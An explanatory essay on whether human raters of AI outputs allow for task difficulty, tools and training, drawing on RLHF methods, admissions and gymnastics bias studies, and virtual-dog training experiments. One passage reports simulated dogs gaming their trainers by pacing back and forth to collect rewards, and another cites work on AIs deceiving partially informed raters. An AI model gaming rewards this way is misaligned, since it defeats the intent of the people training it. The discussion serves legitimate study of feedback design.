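# Do human raters allow for task difficulty and tool access when they judge AI outputs?

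## What raters judge, and what they may not know about how an output was made

AI developers pay raters, also called annotators or labellers, to score their systems' outputs or choose between them, and then train the systems on those judgments. Raters usually see the output but have little information about how hard the task was, which tools the system had, how long it ran, or how much training it had received. Whether raters allow for these conditions when they know of them therefore affects what the systems learn.

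Suppose someone asks when the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol opened. One language model searches the web and replies that it opened on 8 December 1864. Another has no web access and replies, from its training, that it opened in 1864. A rater sees the question and both replies side by side, but isn't told which model could search. Both replies are correct, and she will probably pick the one with the full date because it contains more information. It is less clear whether she would, or should, make the same choice if she knew that the other model had worked from memory.

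### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a language model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the outputs that people prefer. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs or actions. Raters take no part in the last step, which relies on the reward model's predictions of their preferences, on questions they may never have seen.

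The method is older than ChatGPT, which made it widely known. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to video games and simulated robots. Their raters compared video clips of one or two seconds instead of written answers.

A choice between two answers is not yet a score, and the policy needs scores. The usual way from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

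P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Lambert points out that adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences count. The data are also relative. Lambert notes that the answer a rater chose is often only better than the alternative on the screen, not correct in any absolute sense.

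Developers fit the reward model by applying a penalty for each choice a rater makes, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, so if raters keep picking B, r(B) rises relative to r(A). In the standard set-up, the reward model receives the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the rater's reasons. If she picked B out of sympathy for a model without a search engine, training raises B's score as though the text itself were better, and the policy is then trained on that score.

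Human raters are no longer the only source of the training signal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describe two others. A language model can replace the rater, or a program can check the answer directly, which works mainly in mathematics and coding. A program that marks a sum right or wrong gives the same mark whatever the conditions, so it makes no allowance for difficulty unless a developer writes one in. But Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to human preferences, since correctness is only one kind of quality and nobody has a comparable program for checking tone or helpfulness.

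### Conditions of production

The conditions of production are what the maker of an output had to work with. Four of them matter for the question of allowances.

- **Task difficulty.** The opening date of a famous bridge is easier to supply than that of a village footbridge. For a game-playing agent or a robot, difficulty includes the situation from which it starts.
- **Tools.** Web search and code execution are the common ones. With browsing switched on, OpenAI measured average hallucination rates (the rate of false statements that a model presents as fact) of 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, a version of its GPT-5 model, on three sets of factual prompts. With browsing off, OpenAI measured 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% for the same model.
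- **Compute.** A model may answer once, or may have many attempts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, built a question-answering system whose best version wrote 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. A reader of the result sees a single answer either way.
- **Training.** This covers the size of the model as well as the amount and kind of data behind it. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a person asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the person preferred that answer.

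The software that connects a model to its task can matter as much as access to a search engine. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from a test in unfamiliar game-like environments. The same model scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Someone who saw only the scores might assume they came from two different models.

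A rater makes an allowance for difficulty when she gives an output extra credit because its maker worked under hard conditions, or withholds credit because the conditions were easy. In the bridge example, suppose that A deserves 2 and B deserves 1 on quality alone, and that the rater adds 1.5 to B because its maker could not search. She then compares 2 with 2.5, and under the formula she picks A about 38% of the time instead of 73%.

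If she had added the same 1.5 to both answers, the difference would have stayed at 1 and her choices would not have changed. An allowance therefore affects a paired comparison only when the conditions differ between the two outputs. Two answers to the same question share a task, which removes one source of difference. According to Lambert, developers also prefer to collect comparisons of outputs from the current family of models, which narrows the gap in training. But Nakano and colleagues pooled comparisons of answers from models of several sizes, which they had trained with various combinations of methods, into one dataset, and the clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments generally began from different situations. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a single answer, there is no second answer to cancel the allowance.

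The difficulty discussed so far is that of producing an output, which often differs from the difficulty of judging one. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Christiano and colleagues wanted their method to work for tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't demonstrate it, and they used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Judging can also be harder than producing. A model can summarise a long book in seconds, but a rater would need days to check the summary.

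Web search can make an output easier both to produce and to check, so the two effects are hard to separate. Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT collect supporting passages from web pages so that raters could judge the factual accuracy of its answers without doing their own research. A rater who prefers a searched answer with references may prefer it because she can check it, and in that case we can't tell from her choice whether she allowed for task difficulty or tool access. What follows covers only the difficulty of producing an output.

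### Three questions behind one choice

A rater who picks between A and B may be answering any of three questions: how good the output is, how capable its maker is, or what the maker should learn to do. Asking raters to choose the better answer doesn't specify which of these they should judge, and whether they should allow for task difficulty depends on the question.

**How good is this output?** The person who asked about the bridge wants a date. A gives the day and month, and B, which was written without a search engine, does not. A rater judging quality makes a mistake if she credits B for its hard conditions, because they don't help the reader. Knowing the conditions can still help her judge how likely an answer is to be accurate. If she cannot check the date herself, she may reasonably put more trust in an answer that came from a search. This favours the answer made under *easy* conditions,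 whereas an allowance for difficulty would favour the other one.

Raters who are judging how able a model is are right to allow for task difficulty and tool access, because a result is evidence of ability only to the extent that a weaker model would have failed to produce it. Suppose that with web search a strong model gets the year right 99 times in 100 and a weak one 95 times, while from memory the strong model gets it right 80 times and the weak one 20. A correct year from a model with search then multiplies the odds that it is the strong model by 99/95, or about 1.04, while a correct year from memory multiplies them by 4. A rater who gives the two answers equal credit ignores most of the information about ability.

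Developers do treat answering with tools and answering without them as separate abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) includes in its FACTS suite a benchmark that tests factual answers without external tools such as web search. Paired comparisons can also be used to assess a model's ability. Christiano and colleagues liken reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one will beat the other. Liu and colleagues explain that public leaderboards use a close relative of the reward-model formula to rank whole models from people's choices between their answers. A leaderboard scores the model, whereas a reward model scores the individual answer, even though the person choosing may have done exactly the same thing in both cases.

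However, raters need to allow the right amount for difficulty, and their own experience is a doubtful guide to what is hard for a language model. For example, most people could not say when the Clifton bridge opened, but the year probably appears many times in a large model's training text.

People can reasonably disagree about whether ratings used to train a model should allow for the tools it lacked. A model can only learn to choose among the replies open to it. Without a search engine, its best reply may have been to give the year and not invent a day, so a trainer who wants more of that behaviour has reason to reward it. But if the developer intends the finished model to have web access, the model should learn to look the date up, and rewarding it for giving only the year teaches the wrong behaviour.

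Much of the disagreement depends on whether the training process distinguishes answers written with a search engine from answers written without one. If the record shows that the model behind B had no search engine, a developer can reward the bare year in that situation and the full date when search was available. If the reward model receives only the question and the text of the answers, it will reward bare years whether or not the model could search. The case for making an allowance in training is therefore weaker under the standard set-up than it looks in the abstract.

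Raters are unlikely to separate the three questions on their own. The slides for *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF Book describe preferences as dependent on context and framing, and as having many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number. If some raters judged quality and others judged ability, the dataset would still yield a single score for each answer.

### Not knowing and ignoring

A rater who makes no allowance may not know the conditions, or may know them and set them aside.

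The first situation is common. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback without seeing the online content that the model sees. In their mathematical account, a rater in this position forms a belief about what happened out of view and judges by the value she expects under that belief. In the bridge example, suppose the rater cannot check a date. She thinks a searched date is 90% likely to be right and a remembered one 60%, and she considers either origin equally likely. She will then treat the date as 75% likely to be right. Her judgment still takes account of how the model got the date, but it relies on a guess that may be badly wrong.

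Raters who are not told how an output was made may still be able to infer it from the text. GPT-4's answer about the South African president opened with "As of my last update", a strong hint that the model had recalled the name from its training data rather than looked it up. When Nakano and colleagues compared their system's answers with answers from Reddit, they removed all citations so that raters could not easily tell which answers came from which source, but they acknowledged that differences in style remained.

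Raters may also know the conditions and ignore them, which is sometimes what the developer wants. Christiano and colleagues described the work to their contractors as teaching an AI to play Atari games, but asked them to judge what happened in the clips by picking the one in which "better things happen". They also told the raters not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, so it did not matter if one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. The raters could often see these starting conditions on the screen.

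In the bridge example, a rater who does not know about the search engine and a rater who knows but disregards it may both pick A, and their entries in the dataset will be identical. Telling raters about the tools can help only those who did not know. Because ordinary preference data does not distinguish the two cases, a researcher who wants to find out whether raters make allowances has to vary what they know about the conditions, keep the outputs the same, and see whether their choices change. Even then, a shift towards A could mean that raters trust search more, so the researcher also needs outputs whose accuracy raters can check.

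## Admissions officers, managers and sports judges: credit for results won under easy or hard conditions

Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, tested whether people allow for difficulty when they judge other people's results. They ran three experiments in which they told evaluators how easy or hard it had been to do well, and then analysed real admissions to business schools. They concluded that people who had succeeded under easy conditions got too much credit. Weaker evidence from studies of gymnastics judges and essay markers suggests that they instead give extra credit for difficulty.

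### Correspondence bias

Swift and colleagues explain their results by correspondence bias, the tendency to credit a result too much to the performer's ability and too little to the situation. In a classic experiment, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz randomly assigned people to be quizmasters or contestants. The quizmasters wrote questions they knew the answers to, and the contestants missed some of them. Observers rated the quizmasters as more knowledgeable, even though choosing the questions would make anyone look knowledgeable.

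The observers had some excuse, because they watched one quizmaster and one contestant without knowing how many questions a typical contestant would get right. They couldn't work out how much the quizmaster's role had helped. Swift and colleagues wanted to remove this excuse, so they gave evaluators exact information about the situation, in the same units as the performance.

They start from an equation that the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed and Daniel Gilbert later simplified:

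behaviour = disposition + situation, and therefore disposition = behaviour − situation

Disposition here means what the person contributes, such as ability, and situation means how far the conditions raised or lowered the result. If a figure-skating judge is always 0.2 points too generous, we can find the score a skater deserved by subtracting 0.2. Subtraction works only when a result is the sum of ability and ease, so Swift and colleagues built their experiments around cases where this is roughly true.

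### Applicants from strict and lenient colleges

The first experiment used grade point averages (GPAs), which run up to 4.0 in the United States. Twenty-three members of the admissions office at a selective American university acted as an admissions committee for a master's programme in business. Each reviewed nine fictional applicants. Three came from colleges where the average GPA was about 2.4, three from colleges where it was 3.0, and three from colleges where it was 3.6. In each group, one applicant's GPA was 0.3 below the college average, one was at the average and one was 0.3 above it.

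The staff saw each applicant's GPA, the college average and the difference between them, along with a transcript showing the average grade for every course. The researchers also told them that the colleges were similar in quality and selectivity. Each staff member then chose four of the nine applicants to admit.

Applicants from the strictest colleges got in 12% of the time and those from the most lenient colleges 72% of the time, although the two groups had done equally well relative to their classmates. To see how far this is from a full allowance, suppose an evaluator ranks applicants by their GPA minus some fraction of their college's average, where subtracting the whole average is a full allowance and subtracting nothing is none. The last three columns of the table show the results of using this rule to fill the four available places, with ties broken at random.

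| College average | Admitted: 0.3 below average | Admitted: at average | Admitted: 0.3 above average | Admitted: all three | Full allowance | Half allowance | No allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (strict) | 0% | 9% | 26% | 12% | 44% | 11% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% | 49% | 44% | 44% | 33% |
| 3.6 (lenient) | 30% | 91% | 96% | 72% | 44% | 78% | 100% |

With a full allowance, the three applicants who beat their college average take the first three places, and the fourth goes to one of the three who were exactly average. An applicant's college makes no difference, so every group has an admission rate of 44%. The real rates are much closer to the rates expected with a half allowance.

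The staff did take grading into account. Two applicants had a GPA of about 3.3, one from a college with an average of 3.0 and the other from a college with an average of 3.6. Staff admitted the first 87% of the time and the second only 30% of the time. But they didn't adjust enough for grading. They admitted the best applicant from the strictest college slightly less often than the worst applicant from the most lenient one (26% against 30%).

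People could allow for only half of the difference in average grades without meaning to. The staff saw each applicant's GPA and how far it was above or below the average, and they may have counted these as two separate points for or against the applicant. Adding the two gives GPA + (GPA − average), which ranks applicants in the same order as GPA minus half the average.

The staff were afterwards asked to rate the importance of a college's average GPA relative to the applicant's own, and their answers averaged close to "equally important". Swift and colleagues take this to mean that the staff accepted the right rule in principle, since the two numbers should carry equal and opposite weight. But someone who counted a high college average in the applicant's favour could have given the same answer, because the question covered only the size of the weight and not its direction.

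### Managers of punctual and unpunctual airports

In the second experiment, 129 executives on a training course, with an average of 18 years of work experience, imagined running an airline and deciding whom to promote. Each rated twelve airport managers, whose main task was to make flights leave on time. About 85% of flights historically left on time at the easy airports, and about 70% at the hard ones. Managers performed 5 percentage points below their airport's record, in line with it, or 5 points above it. The executives saw on-time figures for the five years before each manager arrived and the five years since.

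Raters scored managers' performance from 1 to 7. Managers who had matched their airport's record averaged 4.79 at easy airports and 4.25 at hard ones. The gap also appeared among weaker managers (3.54 against 3.09) and stronger ones (6.14 against 5.55). If raters had fully allowed for the airport's difficulty, there would have been no gap at any level.

The gap is statistically clear but much smaller than it would have been if the executives had made no allowance. Moving from 5 points below the record to 5 points above it raised a manager's rating by about 2.5 points, or a quarter of a point for each percentage point of punctuality. At that rate, the easy airports' 15-point advantage in punctuality would have raised ratings by about 3.8 points. It raised them by about 0.5, so the executives corrected for roughly 86% of the advantage. This estimate is rough because a gap of 3.8 would barely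 fit on the scale, but it suggests that the executives made a much larger allowance than the admissions staff did.

The experiments can't show why, because the two groups differed in several ways. The executives could compare each manager with the same airport's earlier record, which may be more natural than comparing a student with a college average. They could also rate as many managers highly as they liked. The two groups had different professions and tasks as well.

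Swift and colleagues raise one possible defence of the executives, that improving on an on-time rate of 85% may be more impressive than improving on 70%. Going from 85% to 90% removes a third of the late flights, while going from 70% to 75% removes only a sixth. But this defence does not work for the managers who made things worse. A fall from 85% to 80% increases late flights by a third, while a fall from 70% to 65% increases them by only a sixth, yet the executives still rated the manager at the easy airport higher.

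### Could lenient grading be a sign of a better college?

Admissions staff had a more plausible reason to favour applicants from lenient colleges. In Swift and colleagues' real data, colleges with higher average grades tended to rank higher in *US News & World Report* (a correlation of 0.62) and to have students with higher entrance scores (0.51). Staff who had learned this at work may not have believed, or may have forgotten, that the fictional colleges were equally good. A half allowance would then be correct if better students accounted for half of the difference in average grades.

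The researchers designed their third experiment to rule out such inferences. Online workers bet on contestants in a game of guessing people's weights from photographs. The workers first tried the game themselves with five photographs. They then saw six contestants' guesses for ten photographs next to the true weights, with correct answers in green and incorrect ones in red. For three of the contestants, a guess counted as correct if it was within 4 pounds of the true weight, while for the other three the limit was 30 pounds. Each worker picked the three contestants they thought would do best in a second round, where all contestants had the same 10-pound limit, and earned a lottery ticket for every correct answer their picks gave.

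Swift and colleagues told participants about the two standards and explained that the standards were assigned at random. They also swapped the standards for half of the participants, so each contestant was graded strictly for some people and leniently for others. Nobody had reason to think the leniently graded contestants were better, but 82% of the 156 participants in the analysis picked more leniently graded contestants than strictly graded ones. Everyone had to pick three, so participants who ignored the grading would have done this about half the time.

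This is good evidence that people over-credit easy results even when there is no hidden difference in quality to infer, but it does not prove that the admissions staff did the same. They were professionals who knew about real colleges, while the participants in the weight-guessing game were new to the task and earned 50 cents for about seven and a half minutes' work.

They also lost very little by making this mistake. The contestants they picked averaged 3.56 correct answers out of ten in the second round, against 3.67 for the three whose first-round guesses had been closest. To find the best three, a participant would have had to look through sixty guesses and ignore the colours. Swift and colleagues accept that people with enough time and motivation might have done so, which would have reduced or removed the effect. They describe correspondence bias as a possible default way of judging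 and do not claim that it affects every decision.

### Real admissions decisions

For their fourth study, Swift and colleagues obtained admissions records from four selective American business schools, covering various years between 1999 and 2009. They found average grades for 198 colleges, which accounted for 20,913 of the applicants. They then fitted several statistical models to predict whether a school rejected, waitlisted or admitted each applicant.

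Most of the models have one coefficient for the applicant's relative GPA (the distance from the college average) and another for the college average. If schools fully allow for lenient grading and the model accounts for real differences between colleges, the coefficient for the college average should be about zero. If schools make no allowance, the two coefficients should be equal, because an extra tenth of a grade point counts the same whether it comes from the student's own performance or from grading that raised everyone's GPA.

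In the model that Swift and colleagues rely on most, the coefficients for relative GPA (1.562) and the college's average GPA (1.597) are nearly equal, which implies that admissions staff made no allowance for lenient grading. The model controls for factors including test scores, work experience, the college's ranking, the year and the school that made the decision. An applicant whose college's average GPA was one standard deviation (0.17 points) higher had 31% better odds of moving up from rejection to the waiting list, or from the waiting list to a place. The effect remains when the researchers measure college quality in other ways, and when they look only at applicants from the most highly ranked colleges, whose grading admissions staff probably know best.

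Other models give different results. With interview ratings included, the coefficients are 1.057 and 0.878, which would mean that schools removed about a sixth of the advantage of lenient grading. Including the ratings halves the number of applicants in the analysis. But if graduates of lenient colleges also interview better, a model without the ratings will attribute some of their success in interviews to the college average.

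In two models the college average has no statistically significant effect. One omits both the year and the school that made the decision, and gives estimates of 0.733 for relative GPA and 0.250 for the college average. The other controls for only one of the two, and gives 0.798 and 0.323. If these estimates are accurate, schools removed around two-thirds of the advantage. Swift and colleagues attribute these results to the missing controls, since admission rates ranged from 16% to 39% between schools and from 20% to 33% between years. That explanation is sensible, and the fuller models deserve more weight, but the size of the effect in real admissions is uncertain.

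A third non-significant result actually supports the researchers' case. In one model they replaced relative GPA with the applicant's ordinary GPA, and the coefficient for the college average fell to 0.035. This is the main model written in another way:

1.562 × (GPA − average) + 1.597 × average = 1.562 × GPA + 0.035 × average

To allow fully for the average GPA at an applicant's college, schools would have had to count it against the applicant, with a coefficient of about −1.562. A coefficient near zero means they took GPAs at face value.

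But schools may take GPAs at face value because they don't know colleges' average grades. Swift and colleagues had trouble getting these figures themselves, and the staff in their first experiment estimated that they knew the average at an applicant's college in only 61.5% of cases. Lenient grading may also be correlated with other strengths that the researchers did not measure. The records show that applicants from lenient colleges had an advantage, but not whether evaluators knew about the lenient grading and ignored it.

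### How far to trust these results

The closest thing to a replication is an earlier experiment by the same four researchers, published in 2010, in which students who judged fictional applicants also preferred those from favourable situations. Swift and colleagues also cite independent work on related questions. Wolfers found that voters were more likely to re-elect politicians whose terms had coincided with a strong national economy or, in oil-producing states, a high oil price. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay rose as much with economic conditions outside their control as with their own management. Both findings are less direct than the experiments because nobody gave the evaluators a figure for how much luck had contributed.

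One of the four researchers, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations about other work. According to *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, Harvard placed her on leave in June 2023 and requested the retraction of four articles because of concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. *Inflated Applicants* is not one of those four articles. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record the origins of their data, co-author Don Moore stated that she did not help collect the data for any of its four studies. The other two co-authors gave no information. A message on the same page reports no reason to doubt the data, but it refers to three studies in "the 2010 paper" and so may concern the earlier experiment with students.

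### Gymnastics judges and harder routines

Judges in elite gymnastics have the opposite reputation. After a controversy at the 2004 Olympics, the sport's governing body split the score in two. One panel now scores a routine's difficulty, and another scores its execution out of 10. Since difficulty earns its own points, execution judges should not reward it again.

Morgan and Rotthoff (2014), in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines at the 2009 World Championships received higher execution scores. They called this difficulty bias. World Aquatics, which governs diving, warns judges not to give a difficult dive a better score than it deserves, according to *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks* (2023). The warning shows that officials think this could happen, but not how often it does.

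Rotthoff repeated the analysis in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, using 1,239 scores from four women's events and six men's events at the 2013 World Championships. He compared each gymnast's scores across events, because the best gymnasts can both attempt harder routines and perform them better. Harder routines still went with higher execution scores among women, but he found no relationship among men. The effect among women was much stronger for gymnasts from leading countries, and once he took this into account, it was no longer statistically significant for the other women.

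Comparing a gymnast with herself does not completely solve the problem, because a gymnast who is better on the bars than on the beam will probably choose a harder routine for the bars and also perform it more cleanly. Rotthoff acknowledges that the ideal test would assign difficulty at random, and *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* notes "some identification challenges" in its abstract.

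Mistakes can also link the two scores. The difficulty panel scores only what a gymnast performs, so if she falls and leaves out an element, she may lose points from both panels. Rotthoff's data probably include an extreme example. The lowest execution score is 9.14 standard deviations below the mean. On the women's vault, where the mean is 8.59 and the standard deviation is 0.94, that would be a score of zero. A gymnast who got zero for execution presumably got zero for difficulty too.

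The shape of the relationship between difficulty and execution scores adds to this doubt. In Rotthoff's basic model for women, execution scores rise with difficulty until it is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above average, then fall. Most of the apparent bonus for difficulty therefore comes from low scores on the easiest routines, which is also where failed attempts would appear. Execution judges may well be impressed by difficulty, but these studies don't establish how much of the pattern that explains.

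### Essay markers and harder questions

Hamp-Lyons and Mathias (1994), who studied how experts judge the difficulty of essay questions, suggested that essay markers may make a similar allowance by being more generous to answers when they think the question is hard. We would expect candidates who answer a harder question to get lower marks on average, but this generosity could remove the difference.

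However, we can't tell from marks alone whether this happened. An article on question difficulty published by Cambridge English, an exam board, cites the same study as evidence that question writers are not very good at predicting which questions are hard. If the experts misjudged the questions, there may have been no difference in difficulty for markers to compensate for. A better test would give markers the same essays with different information about how hard the question was. Until someone runs that test, compensation in essay marking remains a reasonable but unproven hypothesis.

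Even if both effects are real, they may not contradict the admissions results. A gymnastics judge can see a difficult move in the routine, and an essay marker can read the question and imagine answering it. The admissions staff had only a number for the college average. Perhaps people give more credit for difficulty they can see or imagine than for difficulty they have to calculate. No study described here tests this explanation.

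### Difficulty looks smaller from outside

An evaluator who wants to allow for difficulty must first estimate it, and people who watch a task seem to judge it to be easier than people who do it. Stinson, Kagan and Pooresmaeili (2024), in *The contribution of sensory information asymmetry and bias of attribution*, studied this with a simple computer task. Participants pushed a ball up a ramp by alternately pressing two keys while simulated gravity pulled it back down. The researchers set gravity at six levels, from 20% to 50% of the most that each participant could resist.

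In every trial, participants went through two tasks and judged which was harder. They performed some of the tasks and watched recordings of others, and they earned extra money for correct answers. The researchers sometimes told them they were watching themselves and sometimes a partner. The recordings were always their own, so any difference in their judgments between the two conditions could only come from whom they believed they were watching.

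The 51 participants in the analysis judged the tasks they performed to be harder than the tasks they watched. It made no difference whether they thought they were watching themselves or someone else. The gap arose because they had less information as spectators, not because they had a flattering view of their own efforts. It also grew as the tasks became harder, which implies that hard and easy tasks look more alike to a spectator than to the person doing them. An evaluator who relied on such impressions would make too small an allowance for difficulty, even if she adjusted perfectly for the difficulty she perceived.

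This was a test of physical effort, and participants judged only how hard the tasks were, not how much credit anyone deserved. People who have tried a task don't necessarily judge others fairly on it, either. All the participants in the weight-guessing experiment had played the game before they placed their bets, and most still preferred the contestants with the lenient standard.

### How these judgments differ from rating an AI output

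The evaluators in Swift and colleagues' experiments had to choose a student, manager or contestant who would do well later, so they were mostly judging ability rather than the quality of an output. It was a mistake for them to ignore how easy a result was to achieve, but it may not be a mistake for a rater who judges only quality.

The wording of a question might not be enough to make raters separate the quality of a result from the ability of whoever produced it. The executives rated each airport manager twice, once for performance and once for worthiness of promotion. For managers who had matched their airport's record, the gap between easy and hard airports was 0.54 points on both ratings. If raters of AI outputs are similar, asking for "quality" or "ability" may change their answers less than a developer would hope. The comparison is imperfect, because a manager's performance is a fact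 about the manager, while the quality of an answer doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Raters of AI outputs would also find it harder to calculate an allowance. The admissions staff could subtract 3.0 from 3.3, but a rater who learns that a language model had no web access has to guess how much a search engine would have helped. The admissions staff fell well short of a full allowance even with the exact figure, which is a reason to expect a small or inconsistent allowance from raters who don't have one. Swift and colleagues also cite research in which people were more prone to correspondence bias when they were busy or distracted, and less prone when they felt accountable to others. Both effects could matter for raters who make many comparisons in a day.

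In other respects, gymnastics judges and essay markers are more like raters of AI outputs, because they score work that they have seen or read. Execution judges are supposed to leave difficulty to another panel, much as Christiano and colleagues told their raters to disregard how a game-playing agent had got into its situation. If execution judges do reward difficulty, such instructions may not fully work. But judges can see how difficult a gymnast's routine is, whereas raters can't tell from a date alone whether a model remembered it or found it online.

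All of these evaluators were judging people, or believed they were. Correspondence bias describes how we explain human behaviour, and it may not apply in the same way to software. Someone who feels that a student at a strict college deserves a better chance might not feel the same about a language model without a search engine.

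## Trainers of a virtual dog: the same step praised or scolded according to earlier behaviour

People who train a simulated agent seem to allow for its earlier behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to walk to a target. Workers tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly until then, and to scold the same step if it had behaved better.

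### Three walks across a grid

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They had to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told them that, because of earlier training, their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route, beginning with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green tiles.

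After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider that ranged from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50, with zero for doing nothing. Each participant trained one dog for three walks. The researchers had programmed the dog's movements in advance, so the feedback had no effect on them. For two walks the dog behaved as its label suggested. On the third, every dog took the alright route, so all participants rated an identical first step.

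| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The last column gives Wilcoxon signed-rank tests of whether a group's ratings lie mostly on one side of zero. A separate test across the three groups found a difference (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the bad dog's ratings differed from those of each of the other two dogs (p < 0.01 for both), but the alright and good dogs' ratings did not differ significantly from each other.

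The evidence that participants were more lenient with the bad dog is stronger than the evidence that they praised it. The result for praise is significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned because they expected positive ratings. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The mean rating is also well below the median, so some participants must have scolded the bad dog quite severely.

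MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. Their means, standard deviations and test results would fit groups of roughly 15 to 25 people, but this is only an estimate.

### Teaching the dog or judging the step

A dog's level of training is one of the conditions under which it performs, and participants gave a poorly trained dog credit that they withheld from better-trained dogs for the same step. They seem to have made a larger allowance for training than the admissions staff made for strict grading, possibly because they had watched the dog's earlier walks, much as the airline executives could see each airport's earlier record.

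Participants were training the dog, so they based their ratings on what it should learn to do. The ratings therefore don't show that they thought the step was better when a bad dog took it. Praise can show a bad dog that it has started to improve, even if the route is still too long, whereas a good dog needs to learn that the same step is a mistake.

Other experiments support the idea that people use rewards to send a message. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of an owner who wants a dog to follow a garden path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that understands the biscuits as "correct" will reach the house, but one that only wants biscuits will do better by walking back and forth along the path forever. In an experiment described in *Social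 is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), some virtual dogs exploited their trainers this way. The trainers kept rewarding the steps along the path, which makes sense if they meant the rewards as comments on the dog's actions.

But a trainer who only wanted to mark steps as correct or incorrect would have scolded the left step in all three groups. Because the groups differed, the feedback must have meant something closer to "better than before" or "worse than before".

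### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues express this idea with a quantity called advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the learner's current policy would be expected to achieve:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the policy, s is the situation and a is the action. Q^π(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the learner takes action a now and then follows its usual policy. V^π(s) is the total expected if it follows that policy from the start. Both totals normally give less weight to later rewards. This compares the action with the learner's own policy, whereas regret compares behaviour with the best that was possible.

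MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three actions: the worst, a middling one and the best. They assume the learner already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so only its habit in this situation matters. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 6 and 10. A poor learner nearly always takes the worst action, so V is about 0 and the middling action has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6, whereas a good learner nearly always takes the best action, so V is about 10 and the same middling action has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4.

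| The learner's usual action | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middling action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Middling | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Best | −10 | −4 | 0 |

If trainers give feedback in proportion to advantage, they will praise the middling action while it is an improvement and scold it once the learner can do better. They will also stop praising the best action once it becomes a habit, because its advantage has fallen to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that textbooks on behaviour analysis recommend both practices. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as an agent learns, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness does not explain why participants in the dog experiment would praise a step in one group and scold it in another.

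However, the dog ratings only partly match the advantage formula. The alright dog had started both earlier walks with the same step to the left, so its advantage was about zero. Under the formula, participants should have left the slider near the middle for this dog and given the lowest rating to the good dog, whose behaviour had become worse. Instead, they rated the alright dog lowest on average. They may have compared it with their goal as well as with its past behaviour, or lost patience because it had ignored their feedback twice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour than that it equals advantage.

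After two walks across the green tiles, a step to the left may also have looked good simply because it was different, without participants considering the dog's training. They may also have expected different things to happen next, although they had all seen an example of the alright route. The researchers varied the dog's label and visible behaviour together, so we can't tell whether the label alone would have changed the ratings.

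The result also comes from a single step in a toy task, and participants knew exactly how well trained the dog was supposed to be. Raters of language models seldom have such clear information. The experiment did not vary the dog's tools or the difficulty of its task. Nor did it measure what participants thought the dog could eventually learn, a belief that might separately affect their feedback.

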